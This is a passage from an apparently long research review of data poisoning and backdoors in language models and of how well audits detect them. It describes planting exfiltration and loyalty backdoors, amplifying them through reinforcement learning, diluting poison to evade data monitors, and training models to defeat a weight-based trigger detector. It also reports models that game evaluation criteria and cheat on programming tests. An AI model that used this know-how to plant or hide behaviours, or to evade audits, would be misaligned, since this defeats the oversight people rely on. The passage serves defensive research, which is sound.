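The counts are also hard to extrapolate. One model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on 50,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of 40 billion tokens, and the rare string then triggered the backdoor on 20.8% of prompts. Three models of the same size were trained on ten times as many poisoned documents in a corpus 2.5 times larger, and the string worked on no more than 9.4% of prompts in any of them. The larger amount of clean text might have diluted the effect, or the 20.8% might have been due to chance,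 since it came from a single run.

Unlike commercial training, the experiment included no midtraining, and its fine-tuning set was small compared with the 2.3 million examples used for Olmo 3. More clean training might weaken the backdoor. On the other hand, the backdoor's success rate rose with model size for both triggers, and the largest model tested is small by current standards.

### When reinforcement learning strengthens a backdoor

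Reinforcement learning made little difference to that backdoor, because running the harmful command earned no reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) studied a behaviour that does earn reward. They used poisoned fine-tuning examples to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to send the user's question to an outside server and use its reply. An attacker running the server could read every question the model sent. After fine-tuning, the models contacted the server in at most 0.2% of their answers.

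The team then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on clean questions with an unaltered grader. They used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The server returned correct answers, so the model usually scored higher when it contacted the server than when it didn't, and the training reinforced the habit.

On the training questions, Qwen3-8B's rate stayed at 0% for 144 steps and then rose to nearly 100% by step 300. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate on the same questions started to change at about step 40 and reached 98%, but it reached only 40% to 65% in three repeat runs. On questions from two datasets that the models had not trained on, the rates were about 20% for Qwen3-8B and 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a version with a trigger, Qwen3-8B's rate on such questions reached about 30% with the trigger and stayed at zero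 without it.

This could look like successful training to the developer. In one run, the share of correct answers rose from 44% to 97%, but use of the server also rose, from 2% to 97%, and accounted for most of the apparent improvement.

The long wait followed by a sudden rise is what a simple model of reinforcement learning predicts. Let p be the chance that an attempt contains the behaviour, and let Δ be the extra reward that the behaviour earns on average. In the plainest form of the method, the logarithm of the odds of the behaviour grows at the rate

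growth rate = η × p × (1 − p) × Δ

where η depends on the learning rate. When p is tiny, the behaviour hardly ever occurs, so the training has few chances to reward it. Solving the equation for a small starting value p₀ gives

time until the sharp rise ≈ 1 / (η × Δ × p₀)

A behaviour that starts at 0.02% therefore takes about ten times as long to start growing quickly as one that starts at 0.2%. GRPO differs from this because it rescales the rewards within each group. The team's version for Qwen3-8B also penalised drifting too far from the starting model, and this penalty could stop a very weak behaviour from growing at all.

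Lai and colleagues found that a weaker backdoor did not grow stronger during the same 600 steps, and they conclude that amplification requires a minimum starting strength. Under the simple model, however, the weaker backdoor might only have needed more training steps. The amount of poison is also uncertain, because they give the poison fraction for the weaker version as 2% but say elsewhere that poison made up less than 1% of the fine-tuning data in their experiments.

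### What this means for a minimum poison count

Most of the fine-tuning counts given earlier come from models tested straight after fine-tuning, which Lai and colleagues show can be misleading. In one experiment, the server attached a piece of insecure code to each correct answer during reinforcement learning, and the model learned to copy it. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B wrote insecure code on new programming tasks, counting only answers it wrote without contacting the server.

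| Poisoned fine-tuning examples | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 80 | 4% | 26% |
| 100 | 6% | 52% |
| 300 | 6% | 72% |

Before reinforcement learning, these models have an almost flat dose-response curve, so a tester would conclude that 300 examples were too few. After reinforcement learning, the half-success count is about 98 examples. The poisoned examples did not contain the insecure code. They taught the model only to contact the server, and the attacker supplied the rest during training.

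The difference in counts was smaller for the version with a trigger. Qwen3-8B abruptly learned to contact the server at 40 to 45 poisoned examples, apparently from fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning could amplify the behaviour with as few as 30 poisoned examples in Qwen3-8B and 9 in Claude Haiku 4.5.

A count of the fine-tuning examples needed, taken before reinforcement learning, is too high for behaviours that increase reward and too low for behaviours that reduce it, since the training will suppress them. An ordinary loyalty would probably get no help from this training, because praising a company's lemonade, for example, doesn't affect a mathematics score. An attacker might get around this by attaching the loyalty to something that does raise the score. When the server added a recommendation for one maker of 3D printers to its correct answers, Qwen3-8B's mentions of that maker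 rose from 7% to 68% on questions it had not trained on. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the recommendation because it identified the text as an attempt to make it advertise a product.

The attack also has demanding requirements. The model needs internet access during reinforcement learning, and the attacker's server has to stay online and give better answers than the model can. The team met the last requirement by using questions from public datasets with known answers. The team planted the behaviour in fine-tuning and expects a backdoor from pre-training to grow in the same way, but did not test one.

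Ordinary tests can miss a behaviour that is rare before reinforcement learning starts but common enough that the training could strengthen it. If a behaviour never appears on 500 test prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence). Qwen3-8B made 64 attempts per step of reinforcement learning, so even a rate of 0.1% would produce the behaviour about once every 16 steps.

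The same problem affects any test of the priming hypothesis. Suppose a primed model and a control receive identical poisoned fine-tuning, and documents about a company raise the starting rate of a rewarded behaviour from 0.02% in the control to 0.2% in the primed model. A test with a few hundred prompts would probably find no difference between the two, but by the simple formula the behaviour would start rising rapidly in a tenth of the time in the primed model. In a training run of fixed length, it might appear only in that model.

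## How well do audits find a behaviour planted in fine-tuning alone?

If pre-training makes hidden behaviours harder to find, audits should catch them less often than behaviours planted by fine-tuning alone. Existing audits of behaviours planted by fine-tuning alone provide the baseline. Black-box audits almost never find these behaviours, so an experiment that used only black-box methods could hardly detect a further drop. Data audits and white-box audits find them more often, which makes a drop easier to detect.

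### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 60,237 machine-written conversations. In some, a user with extreme views wants to help a particular politician, and the assistant encourages the user. In the others, the user is not extreme or supports a different politician, and the assistant refuses. The refusals train the model to encourage only users with extreme views who want to help that particular politician.

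The team tested the models on new conversations, written by a different language model from those that wrote the training data. When the user was extreme and supported the target politician, the models showed the loyalty in about 70% of conversations at all three sizes. They stayed neutral in at least 97.5% of conversations without an extreme user and at least 99% of those about another politician.

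Another 7-billion-parameter model, trained without the contrasting examples, showed the behaviour slightly more often when it was meant to (77%) but was much less selective. It also encouraged extreme acts in 19% of conversations about other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the target, and in 39% of conversations where the user wanted to act against the target. An auditor is more likely to find a behaviour by chance when it also appears outside its intended conditions.

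The team's fixed-trigger backdoor also appeared without its trigger at first. It took fewer than 1,000 samples to plant, but at around 1,000 samples it appeared on 21% of prompts without the trigger. This figure had fallen to 1% by 16,000 samples. An attacker may therefore need far more data to hide a behaviour than to plant it. If priming reduced only the amount of data needed for planting, an attacker who used just enough to plant the behaviour could end up with a model that is easier to catch.

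These models' pre-training data contained no planted documents, but it probably included text about the politician. The results are therefore a baseline for the effect of planted documents. They don't show how well audits would work on a model whose pre-training data never mentioned its principal.

### What questioning the models revealed

Lamerton and Roger tried five black-box methods with prepared prompts: asking the model directly about its loyalty, writing the opening of its answer, writing the opening of what looked like its private notes, removing the chat format so that the model continued a text, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. Each method produced 30 responses per model at each level of auditor knowledge. A detection meant that the model revealed the specific loyalty or acted on it.

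| What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The activating condition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The principal | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both the principal and the condition | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

These are averages over the five methods. The best single result for an auditor who knew only the principal was 17% (5 of 30 responses), from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. Each zero in the table covers 150 responses, so the true rate could be as high as about 2.5%.

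Models often invent hidden objectives when asked leading questions, so an auditor who knows the principal may have to deal with false confessions. Across all the audits, an AI judge flagged 106 responses as detections, but the team accepted only 71 after checking them by hand. The team could do this because they knew what the loyalty was, whereas a real auditor would have to decide which confessions to believe without knowing it.

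Knowing the activating condition did not help, perhaps because an auditor posing as an extremist must still name the right politician. The team also used Petri, an automated tool in which an AI system holds long conversations with the model under audit, 20 per model at each level. At the first four levels, Petri mostly gave trained and untrained models about the same scores.

When Petri was given both the principal and the condition, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But the model with 1.5 billion parameters gave similar answers in 70% of conversations without the loyalty fine-tuning. Encouraging an extremist is therefore weak evidence of loyalty if the model also does so without that fine-tuning.

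Comparing politicians gives better evidence. With full knowledge and the five prepared methods, the 7-billion-parameter model gave loyal responses 18% of the time for its own politician and 4% to 8% for four others. An auditor could in theory test every plausible pair of principal and condition this way, but testing 100 politicians under 20 conditions, with 20 conversations per pair, would take 40,000 conversations for one model. Lamerton and Roger conclude that auditors would have to start with the most likely candidates.

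The detection rates were low partly because the loyalty appeared less often in Petri's improvised conversations than in ones resembling the training data. It would therefore also fail to appear in some real situations where the attacker wanted it. The team thinks an attacker with better data could fix this. A loyalty that appeared in more situations would be more useful to the attacker, but it would also give auditors more chances to see it.

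### Reading the training data

The data audit worked better. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models with 7 billion parameters, diluting the poison with ordinary chat conversations. They kept the number of poison exposures at about 48,000, roughly doubling the training set each time they halved the poison fraction. They checked how many of the 100 conversations that Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most worrying in each mix came from the poisoned set.

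| Poison fraction | Activation rate | Highest-rated conversations | Poisoned ones among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The differences in activation rate could be chance. The drop in precision looks like the base-rate effect described earlier. In every sample, the monitor gave its highest rating to two clean conversations. The samples should have contained about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave its highest rating to roughly a third to a half of the poisoned conversations each time. It probably recognised poison about equally well in all three mixes, although the counts are too small to be sure.

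Lamerton and Roger point out that even at the lowest fraction, one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. If the monitor catches 40% of the poisoned conversations, a sample of 100 conversations has about a 72% chance of containing at least one that it catches, and a sample of 500 has over a 99% chance. The auditor would also have to check about 10 false alarms, which is manageable.

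At a poison fraction of 0.1%, the same monitor's precision would be only about 2%. But an attacker who needs 48,000 exposures to instil the loyalty would have to dilute them in a training set of 48 million conversations, far more than most developers use for fine-tuning. If priming cut the number of exposures to 4,800, a set of 4.8 million would give the same fraction.

Dilution also made the finished models harder to audit. When the auditor knew the principal, the five prepared methods succeeded on at most 0.7% of responses, compared with 3.3% for the main model of the same size. With full knowledge, Petri elicited the loyalty in 3 of 20 conversations with one diluted model and in none with the other two. A fair test of priming would therefore need to use the same poison fraction in both groups, or the effect of dilution could be mistaken for an effect of pre-training.

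The monitor's task was easy in one respect, because the poisoned conversations included an assistant openly encouraging extreme acts. *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, a LessWrong post, reports that some poisoned data has passed much stronger filters.

### Examples that do nothing on their own

A monitor that rates conversations one at a time can work only if individual examples look suspicious. Clarke and colleagues trained a model to answer in German in response to a name. The 5,000 poisoned examples were lists of numbers written by a model that tended to answer in German. They contained no German, and a reader would find nothing wrong with any of them.

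A more careful auditor might fine-tune a test model on the suspect examples to see what they do. This would not have worked either, since the examples had no effect until the team added clean lists. In another experiment, the team kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the poison fraction. The model never answered in German when all the examples were clean or all were poisoned, but did so on 59% of prompts with the name when 30% were poisoned. (A separate set of runs gave 37% at the same fraction, so the height of the peak is uncertain.)

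The same thing can happen with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant gaming the criteria used to judge its work, under a prompt that asks for this. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4.3% of the time before training and 6.7% after training on those examples alone. When 80% of the examples were clean, the rate was 15.7% after the same number of training steps. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed at about its original level.

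The clean data usually has to resemble the poison to activate it. The German answers disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists. Replacing half of the lists lowered the rate of German answers from 34% to 28% or 10%, depending on who had written the answers to the instructions. But in the experiment on gaming the criteria, one set of general instructions raised the misalignment rate to 9.7%, so a developer's ordinary data could activate some poison unintentionally.

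### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on ridge regression, a standard method of fitting data that penalises large coefficients. Suppose each poisoned example shows one unit of the trait (a tendency to answer in German) and each clean example shows none. The model can attribute the trait to the task, which is continuing a list of numbers, or to the trigger, which is the name. Let t be the contribution of the task and g the contribution of the trigger. Training then tries to keep three quantities small:

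1. The error on the poisoned examples. They contain both the task and the trigger, so the model predicts t + g where the correct value is 1. For n_p poisoned examples, the squared error is n_p × (1 − t − g)².
2. The error on the clean examples. They contain only the task, so the model predicts t where the correct value is 0. For n_c clean examples, the squared error is n_c × t².
3. The penalty for moving away from the original model, which is a × t² + c × g².

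The constant a is much smaller than c. The task affects the whole prompt and answer, so linking the trait to it takes only a small change to the model. Linking the trait to the name takes a larger change because the name is only one word.

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to t and g are both zero, which gives

n_p × (1 − t − g) = (a + n_c) × t

n_p × (1 − t − g) = c × g

Solving these for g gives

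g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

An ordinary chat has no list of numbers to continue, so the task contributes nothing there, and g is the strength of the trait when the name appears. The table uses the paper's illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

| Poisoned examples | Matching clean examples | Strength of the trait with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
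| 5,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 25% |

Without clean examples, a language model most easily learns to associate the trait with the task, and adding more poisoned examples doesn't change that. Clean examples show the task without the trait, so the model has to associate the trait with the trigger instead. If the clean examples only partly resemble the poisoned ones, their number, n_c, is replaced by q × n_c, where q ranges from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for data of the same kind. In this mathematical model, no amount of unrelated data has any effect.

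The formula also gives a minimum poison count. With unlimited clean data, the last term disappears and g approaches 1 / (1 + c/n_p). To reach a strength of L, an attacker therefore needs

n_p > c × L / (1 − L)

Reaching half strength therefore takes more than c poisoned examples, or 1,500 with these constants, however much clean data is used. In the experiments with 100,000 clean lists, the model answered in German 0% of the time with 400 poisoned examples, 18% with 500 and 70% with 1,500.

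Because the behaviour needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, a filter does not have to catch them all. In this set-up, removing 92% of the 5,000 poisoned examples would have left 400, too few to work. However, a defender would struggle to recognise any of them. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the effect in all nine settings the team tested, but a defender would not know which feature to remove. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardising anything that reveals where an example came from, such as a template, before mixing data from different sources, though they have not tested this.

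The regression model predicts that poisoned examples alone will never produce the backdoor, but Gemma-3-4b-it learned it from about 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean ones. The regression model also doesn't account for how many poisoned examples each batch contains. Clean data can strengthen the backdoor, but with only 500 poisoned examples, adding more clean data weakened it once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example.

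An auditor therefore needs to test a suspect set of examples together with the data it will join. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, all that data was in the same fine-tuning set. Under the priming hypothesis, some of it would be in the pre-training data, which the auditor may not have.

### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods, but they expect them to do better and invite others to test them on their models. One candidate compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues do this as follows:

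1. They run both versions of the model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the activations for the first five tokens in a middle layer.
2. They subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the result over all the samples. Most effects of the particular text cancel out, leaving whatever fine-tuning changed everywhere.
3. They translate the average difference into words, or add an amplified version of it to the model's activations while the model writes.

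For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", and the amplified model wrote text that resembled a baking manual. The web text had nothing to do with baking. The auditor also does not need to have the fine-tuning data or know its topic.

The team tested this on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts, and others had learned to give harmful advice, to love cats or to keep a word secret. Auditing agents based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model's fine-tuning was for. Some received the results of the activation comparison, while others could only prompt the original and fine-tuned models.

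| Auditing agent | Prompts it could send | Found the broad purpose | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | None | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences helped the agent far more than extra prompts did. They also worked when the agent had only the original pre-trained model for comparison, rather than the version from just before the narrow fine-tuning. In tests on five sets of false facts, the agent did about equally well with either model.

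Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions during training by shifting its activations towards baking, whatever the text is about. When the team removed this shift, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

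Adding unrelated text to the training set largely removes the traces. The team mixed 40,000 documents about false facts with different amounts of pre-training text. Even 4,000 added documents weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000 added, none of the agents reached an average grade above 2 out of 5, where 2 meant identifying only the topic. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

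The method would therefore probably do far worse than 91% on a poisoned model from a real developer. In the mixture where the agents failed, half of the documents were still about the false facts. In Lamerton and Roger's diluted mixes, the poison was at most an eighth of the data, and many of the attacks described earlier used less than 1%. Poisoned chat conversations may leave different traces from documents, but with so little poison, the method would have much less to detect.

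Backdoors are a further problem because the auditor's web text is unlikely to contain the trigger. Clarke and colleagues' measurements inside two of their models show how much this could matter. They measured how an instruction to answer in German changes the original model's activations, then how far each fine-tuned model's activations had moved in the same direction. The instruction itself produces a change of 736 on this scale.

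| Training data | Prompts with the trigger name | Prompts with other names |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 poisoned examples | 100 | 51 |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples | 600 | About 29 |

The model trained only on poison had moved slightly towards German on every kind of prompt, although it never answered in German. The model with the working backdoor had moved much further when the name appeared and hardly at all otherwise. The clean data therefore made the backdoor work and removed some of the trace it left on ordinary prompts. The comparison used only one model of each kind. The team also knew to look for German, and an auditor who didn't know that would have found even less.

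### Reading a trigger from the weights

An auditor who reads a model's weights does not have to guess the trigger, because the weights are the same whether or not the trigger is in the input. Khilar used this to look for triggers in the small models trained on questions about capital cities. Besides the suspect model and its base, the auditor needs about six clean fine-tuned versions of that base, which need not be trained on the same task as the suspect model.

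The method scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes from fine-tuning affect the early layers' response to it. If fine-tuning trained the model to detect a particular word, that word's score should be unusually high.

The raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever its purpose. Two unrelated clean models' scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in the clean models:

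z = (score in the suspect model − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

If a token scores 5.5 and its clean scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, its z is only 0.5. If another token scores 2.8 and its clean scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its z is 8, which makes it much more suspicious despite its lower raw score. The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and reports the token with the highest value, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

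Khilar fixed these rules, then tested them on triggers designed afterwards. The token the method reported was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It was also correct for all six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar does not count these because that model had learned the capital-city task poorly. The training data included harmless decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger, so the method could not succeed just by detecting unusual openings.

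The same scores can indicate whether a model has a backdoor at all. At first, the method falsely flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained with a lower learning rate. After Khilar adjusted for the size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still flagged all the backdoored models in that test. Six clean models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low enough for screening thousands of models.

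The test conditions were favourable in other ways. The test used one artificial task and one kind of misbehaviour, and 12.5% of the training examples contained the trigger. No model had more than about half a billion parameters. Poisoning may be harder to detect in larger models, since another detector that uses only weights distinguished clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but not much better than chance at 7 billion.

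Attackers who know how the method works can also defeat it. Under one such attack, the method failed on all 16 models. Another attack trained the models to keep the trigger's score low. The method then failed on all eight models, two at each of four strengths, and the attack neither weakened the backdoor nor made the models less accurate. The trigger still had the highest score in some part of each model, so a longer list of candidates might have included it. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms a longer list would cause.

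This method can find a trigger without locating the backdoor. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the method reads, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method also named the trigger of one model whose backdoor no longer worked. An auditor would have to run the model with the suspected phrase to check whether the backdoor still works.

It is unclear how this would carry over to secret loyalties. Khilar tested only fixed phrases, whereas a loyalty responds to a kind of situation that people can describe in many ways. The principal's name might stand out in the weights, which would be a valuable clue because Lamerton and Roger's black-box auditors most needed to know the principal's identity.

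## Does a behaviour that builds on pre-training become harder to find?

Kwon gives reasons to expect that priming hides an attack from someone who reads the fine-tuning data. It is less clear whether priming also hides the behaviour from someone who examines the finished model. If the model already has the relevant concepts, fine-tuning has less to change, so an auditor who looks for changes has less to find. But auditors can also name a familiar concept and search for it. Nobody has audited the same behaviour in models with and without the earlier concept. The existing studies differ in model, behaviour and audit, so comparing their detection rates would not show how much the concept matters.

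### Audits that need a clean reference

Several white-box methods, including the activation differences and weight scores described earlier, compare a suspect model with an earlier version of itself. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, matched each neuron of a fine-tuned model, one of the small units that make up much of the model, with its counterpart in the base model. They found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons had acquired in pre-training, and the comparison still helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Reuse alone therefore doesn't defeat this kind of audit, provided that the base model doesn't already have the hidden behaviour.

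If an attacker plants a whole backdoor in pre-training, comparing the finished model with its base model may not reveal it. Both models contain the backdoor, so subtracting one from the other leaves mainly the effects of clean training. For Hu and colleagues' largest model, comparing the versions before and after fine-tuning would mostly show that it had learned the chat format.

Priming could weaken the comparison without ruining it. Suppose a model reliably favours the soft-drink company once its activations have shifted towards the company by 10 units, and ordinary fine-tuning shifts 10,000 other concepts by random amounts with a standard deviation of 2 units. If poisoned fine-tuning produces the whole shift, the shift is five standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance. If planted web pages had already produced 6 of the 10 units, the comparison shows only the other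 4, or two standard deviations. About 230 of the other concepts would shift at least that far in the same direction by chance.

These invented numbers are for a case where the pages gave the model part of the tendency, but Kwon's argument requires them to give it only knowledge. A model can know what a company sells without its activations shifting towards the company on unrelated text, and the whole tendency would then still show up as a difference. Losing a clean reference is therefore a bigger problem for auditors when pre-training has taught the model some of the behaviour itself.

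An auditor might try comparing the suspect model with a checkpoint from earlier in pre-training. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first appears on average after 0.4% of the run, when the model has hardly learned anything. A checkpoint from 40% of the way through would have trained on about 100 of them. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents spread over a full run were too few to implant their gibberish backdoor, so this checkpoint might lack the backdoor. But it would also lack everything else the model learned later, and the poison would account for a tiny part of the difference between the two. Another developer's model would not work as a substitute, because its neurons do not correspond to those of the suspect model.

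### Backdoors in the ordinary language machinery

One way to detect a hidden behaviour without a reference is to look for unusual activity inside the suspect model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that this will work on backdoors from pre-training. They studied GAPERON, a family of French and English models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training, so that a three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French or German.

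The team wanted to know whether the trigger works through parts that the model already uses to choose a language. They looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, and tested them by a technique called activation patching:

1. They took 1,000 English passages published after the models' training data ended, and added either the real trigger or one of ten fake Latin phrases of the same length.
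2. In a run with a fake phrase, they replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger.
3. They measured how much this raised the probability of the first token of a French or German continuation.

The score for each head is

Δ = log p(token, with the head's output replaced) − log p(token, with a fake phrase)

With natural logarithms, a score of 2.3 means that the replacement made the token about ten times as likely. The ten heads with the highest scores are the trigger heads. To find the heads that normally handle language, the team repeated the procedure without any Latin phrase. They used passages in French, German, Italian or Spanish in place of the real trigger and English passages in place of the fake one.

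They measured the overlap between the two sets by the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads in the two sets together. For two sets of ten with X heads in common,

J = X / (20 − X)

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the models and the two languages, so three to six of the ten trigger heads were also language heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the sets shared five heads for French and six for German. Ten heads picked at random would give an index below 0.01, and the chance that they would share five is less than one in a million.

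The shared heads also produced similar outputs in both settings. In each model, the team took the head that mattered most across both settings and compared its average output under a trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for outputs pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Outputs for different languages were much less similar.

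Switching off the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. It had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues think these models had trained on so much French that they had other ways of producing it. A defender who switched off the shared heads would therefore damage the model's ordinary German and could leave the French backdoor working.

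An anomaly detector learns what a model's activations normally look like and flags those that don't fit. It would catch a trigger that caused an unfamiliar pattern, but if the trigger activates the heads that normally produce French, much of the activity resembles what normally happens when someone writes to the model in French. The team concludes that such detectors can miss this kind of trigger. They suggest instead watching the heads already known to control a behaviour, since strong activity in the French heads would be odd during a conversation in English. The defender would have to decide in advance which behaviours to watch, and language is an easier choice than, say, favouritism towards a drinks company.

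The team did not test a detector, so the blind spot is an inference from the overlap. They also did not compare these backdoors with similar ones planted by fine-tuning. Any backdoor that produces French probably has to use heads that help produce French, regardless of when it was planted, and Shone and Dunlap found reuse after fine-tuning too. Although the overlap is good evidence that a backdoor can reuse existing components, it is weak evidence that planting the backdoor during pre-training makes reuse more likely.

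A triggered behaviour also can't rely entirely on mechanisms from pre-training, because the model has to recognise the Latin phrase, which an ordinary French passage doesn't require. Lasnier and colleagues found that information about the trigger forms in the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, well before most of the shared heads. Khilar's method searches the weights of the early layers for triggers, so it might still find a phrase whose later effects look normal, but it would need a clean base model.

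In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about detection. They built a scanner for backdoors like those in sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave well until a certain condition appears. They found that such models tend to memorise poisoned examples and can be made to leak them, and that the trigger produces distinctive patterns in the attention heads and output probabilities. This is compatible with shared heads, because a familiar head can still be active in an unfamiliar pattern. Results were less encouraging on the benchmark in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which covers several kinds of attack, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was.

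### What conversation with the model can miss

A backdoor planted in pre-training also goes through much more clean training before anyone audits the model. Souly and colleagues planted a German backdoor using three ways of mixing in the poisoned data, then continued pre-training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate started near 100% and fell slowly, at a different speed for each mixture. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

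The backdoor was also precise in several of the poisoned models, which kept high near-trigger accuracy. An auditor who tried a phrase similar to the trigger would usually have seen ordinary English. Precision can improve with more training data, as it did for Lamerton and Roger's fixed-trigger backdoor. If clean training removes accidental activations faster than it weakens the response to the real trigger, an auditor would be less likely to find an old backdoor by chance than a recent one.

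Talking to a model can also mislead an auditor about a behaviour that has no trigger. In the trading experiments, Baines and colleagues compared how two models trained on Charter documents talked. One kept following the Charter after only ambiguous examples, while the other had learned to act against it from 164 profit examples.

In chat tests, the two models answered questions on the Charter's rules with similar accuracy, including the two rules that no example demonstrated. They recited the Charter about equally often, in both trading and unrelated conversations, and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. An auditor who relied on these answers would have concluded that both models followed the Charter, although one of them usually chose the cheapest crew. The documents still influenced what the models said about their motives after 164 examples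 had changed their behaviour.

Testing the models' actual decisions could tell them apart. When the team raised the price of the Charter's crew relative to the cheapest one, the model given only ambiguous examples kept choosing the Charter's crew at about the same rate, while the other model chose it much less often. An auditor who suspects a loyalty to a drinks company could similarly vary how much a recommendation costs the user and see whether the advice changes, but would have to know which decisions to test.

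Neither model was trained in how to conceal its motive, and both were trained on the same documents. The comparison therefore shows that chat tests can miss a large difference in behaviour, but not that the documents caused them to miss it. Testing that would have required interviewing models that had learned the same two ways of choosing, but from examples alone.

### Searching for a familiar concept

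Concepts from pre-training could help auditors because tools for recognising them already exist. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which match something people can name, such as a country or a type of legal text. Auditors can train one on an ordinary model and then apply it to a fine-tuned version. If fine-tuning has attached a hidden behaviour to a familiar concept, the matching feature may be active where it should not be. A concept that was entirely new to the model might have no feature of its own.

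In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested such tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for one country's geopolitical interests, and had been trained not to confess it. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any was right. The team repeated each audit 16 times.

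One model gave answers sceptical of regulating AI whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified this bias in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until it noticed the bias.

The agent also succeeded in 15 of 16 audits with a tool that doesn't need access to the target model's internals. A helper model wrote many possible openings for the target's answers and collected the results. The tool does need an interface that lets the auditor write the start of the target's answer.

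Finding a relevant feature also doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find the behaviour. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the right output only for the known tests. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. The feature pointed to the subject but didn't reveal the cheating. A feature for a drinks company would leave an auditor with a similar problem, since it can be active for many innocent reasons.

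A third model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, which makes it more like a loyalty with an activating condition. None of the white-box tools helped. But when a helper model got the target to write the user's side of many conversations, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of a version trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of a version trained on conversations. The imagined users often claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the condition. Lamerton and Roger tried a related method on their loyal models with far less success, so how well this approach works depends heavily on the model and the audit.

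Familiar subjects can also reveal poisoned data. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda report in *GhostBusters* (November 2026) that an automated method could, without labelled examples, identify the trait planted in the *Phantom Transfer* datasets, which make models favour particular public figures. Their tests also included clean datasets for comparison, which an auditor of a real training set may not have.

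### Are behaviours learned from documents easier to find?

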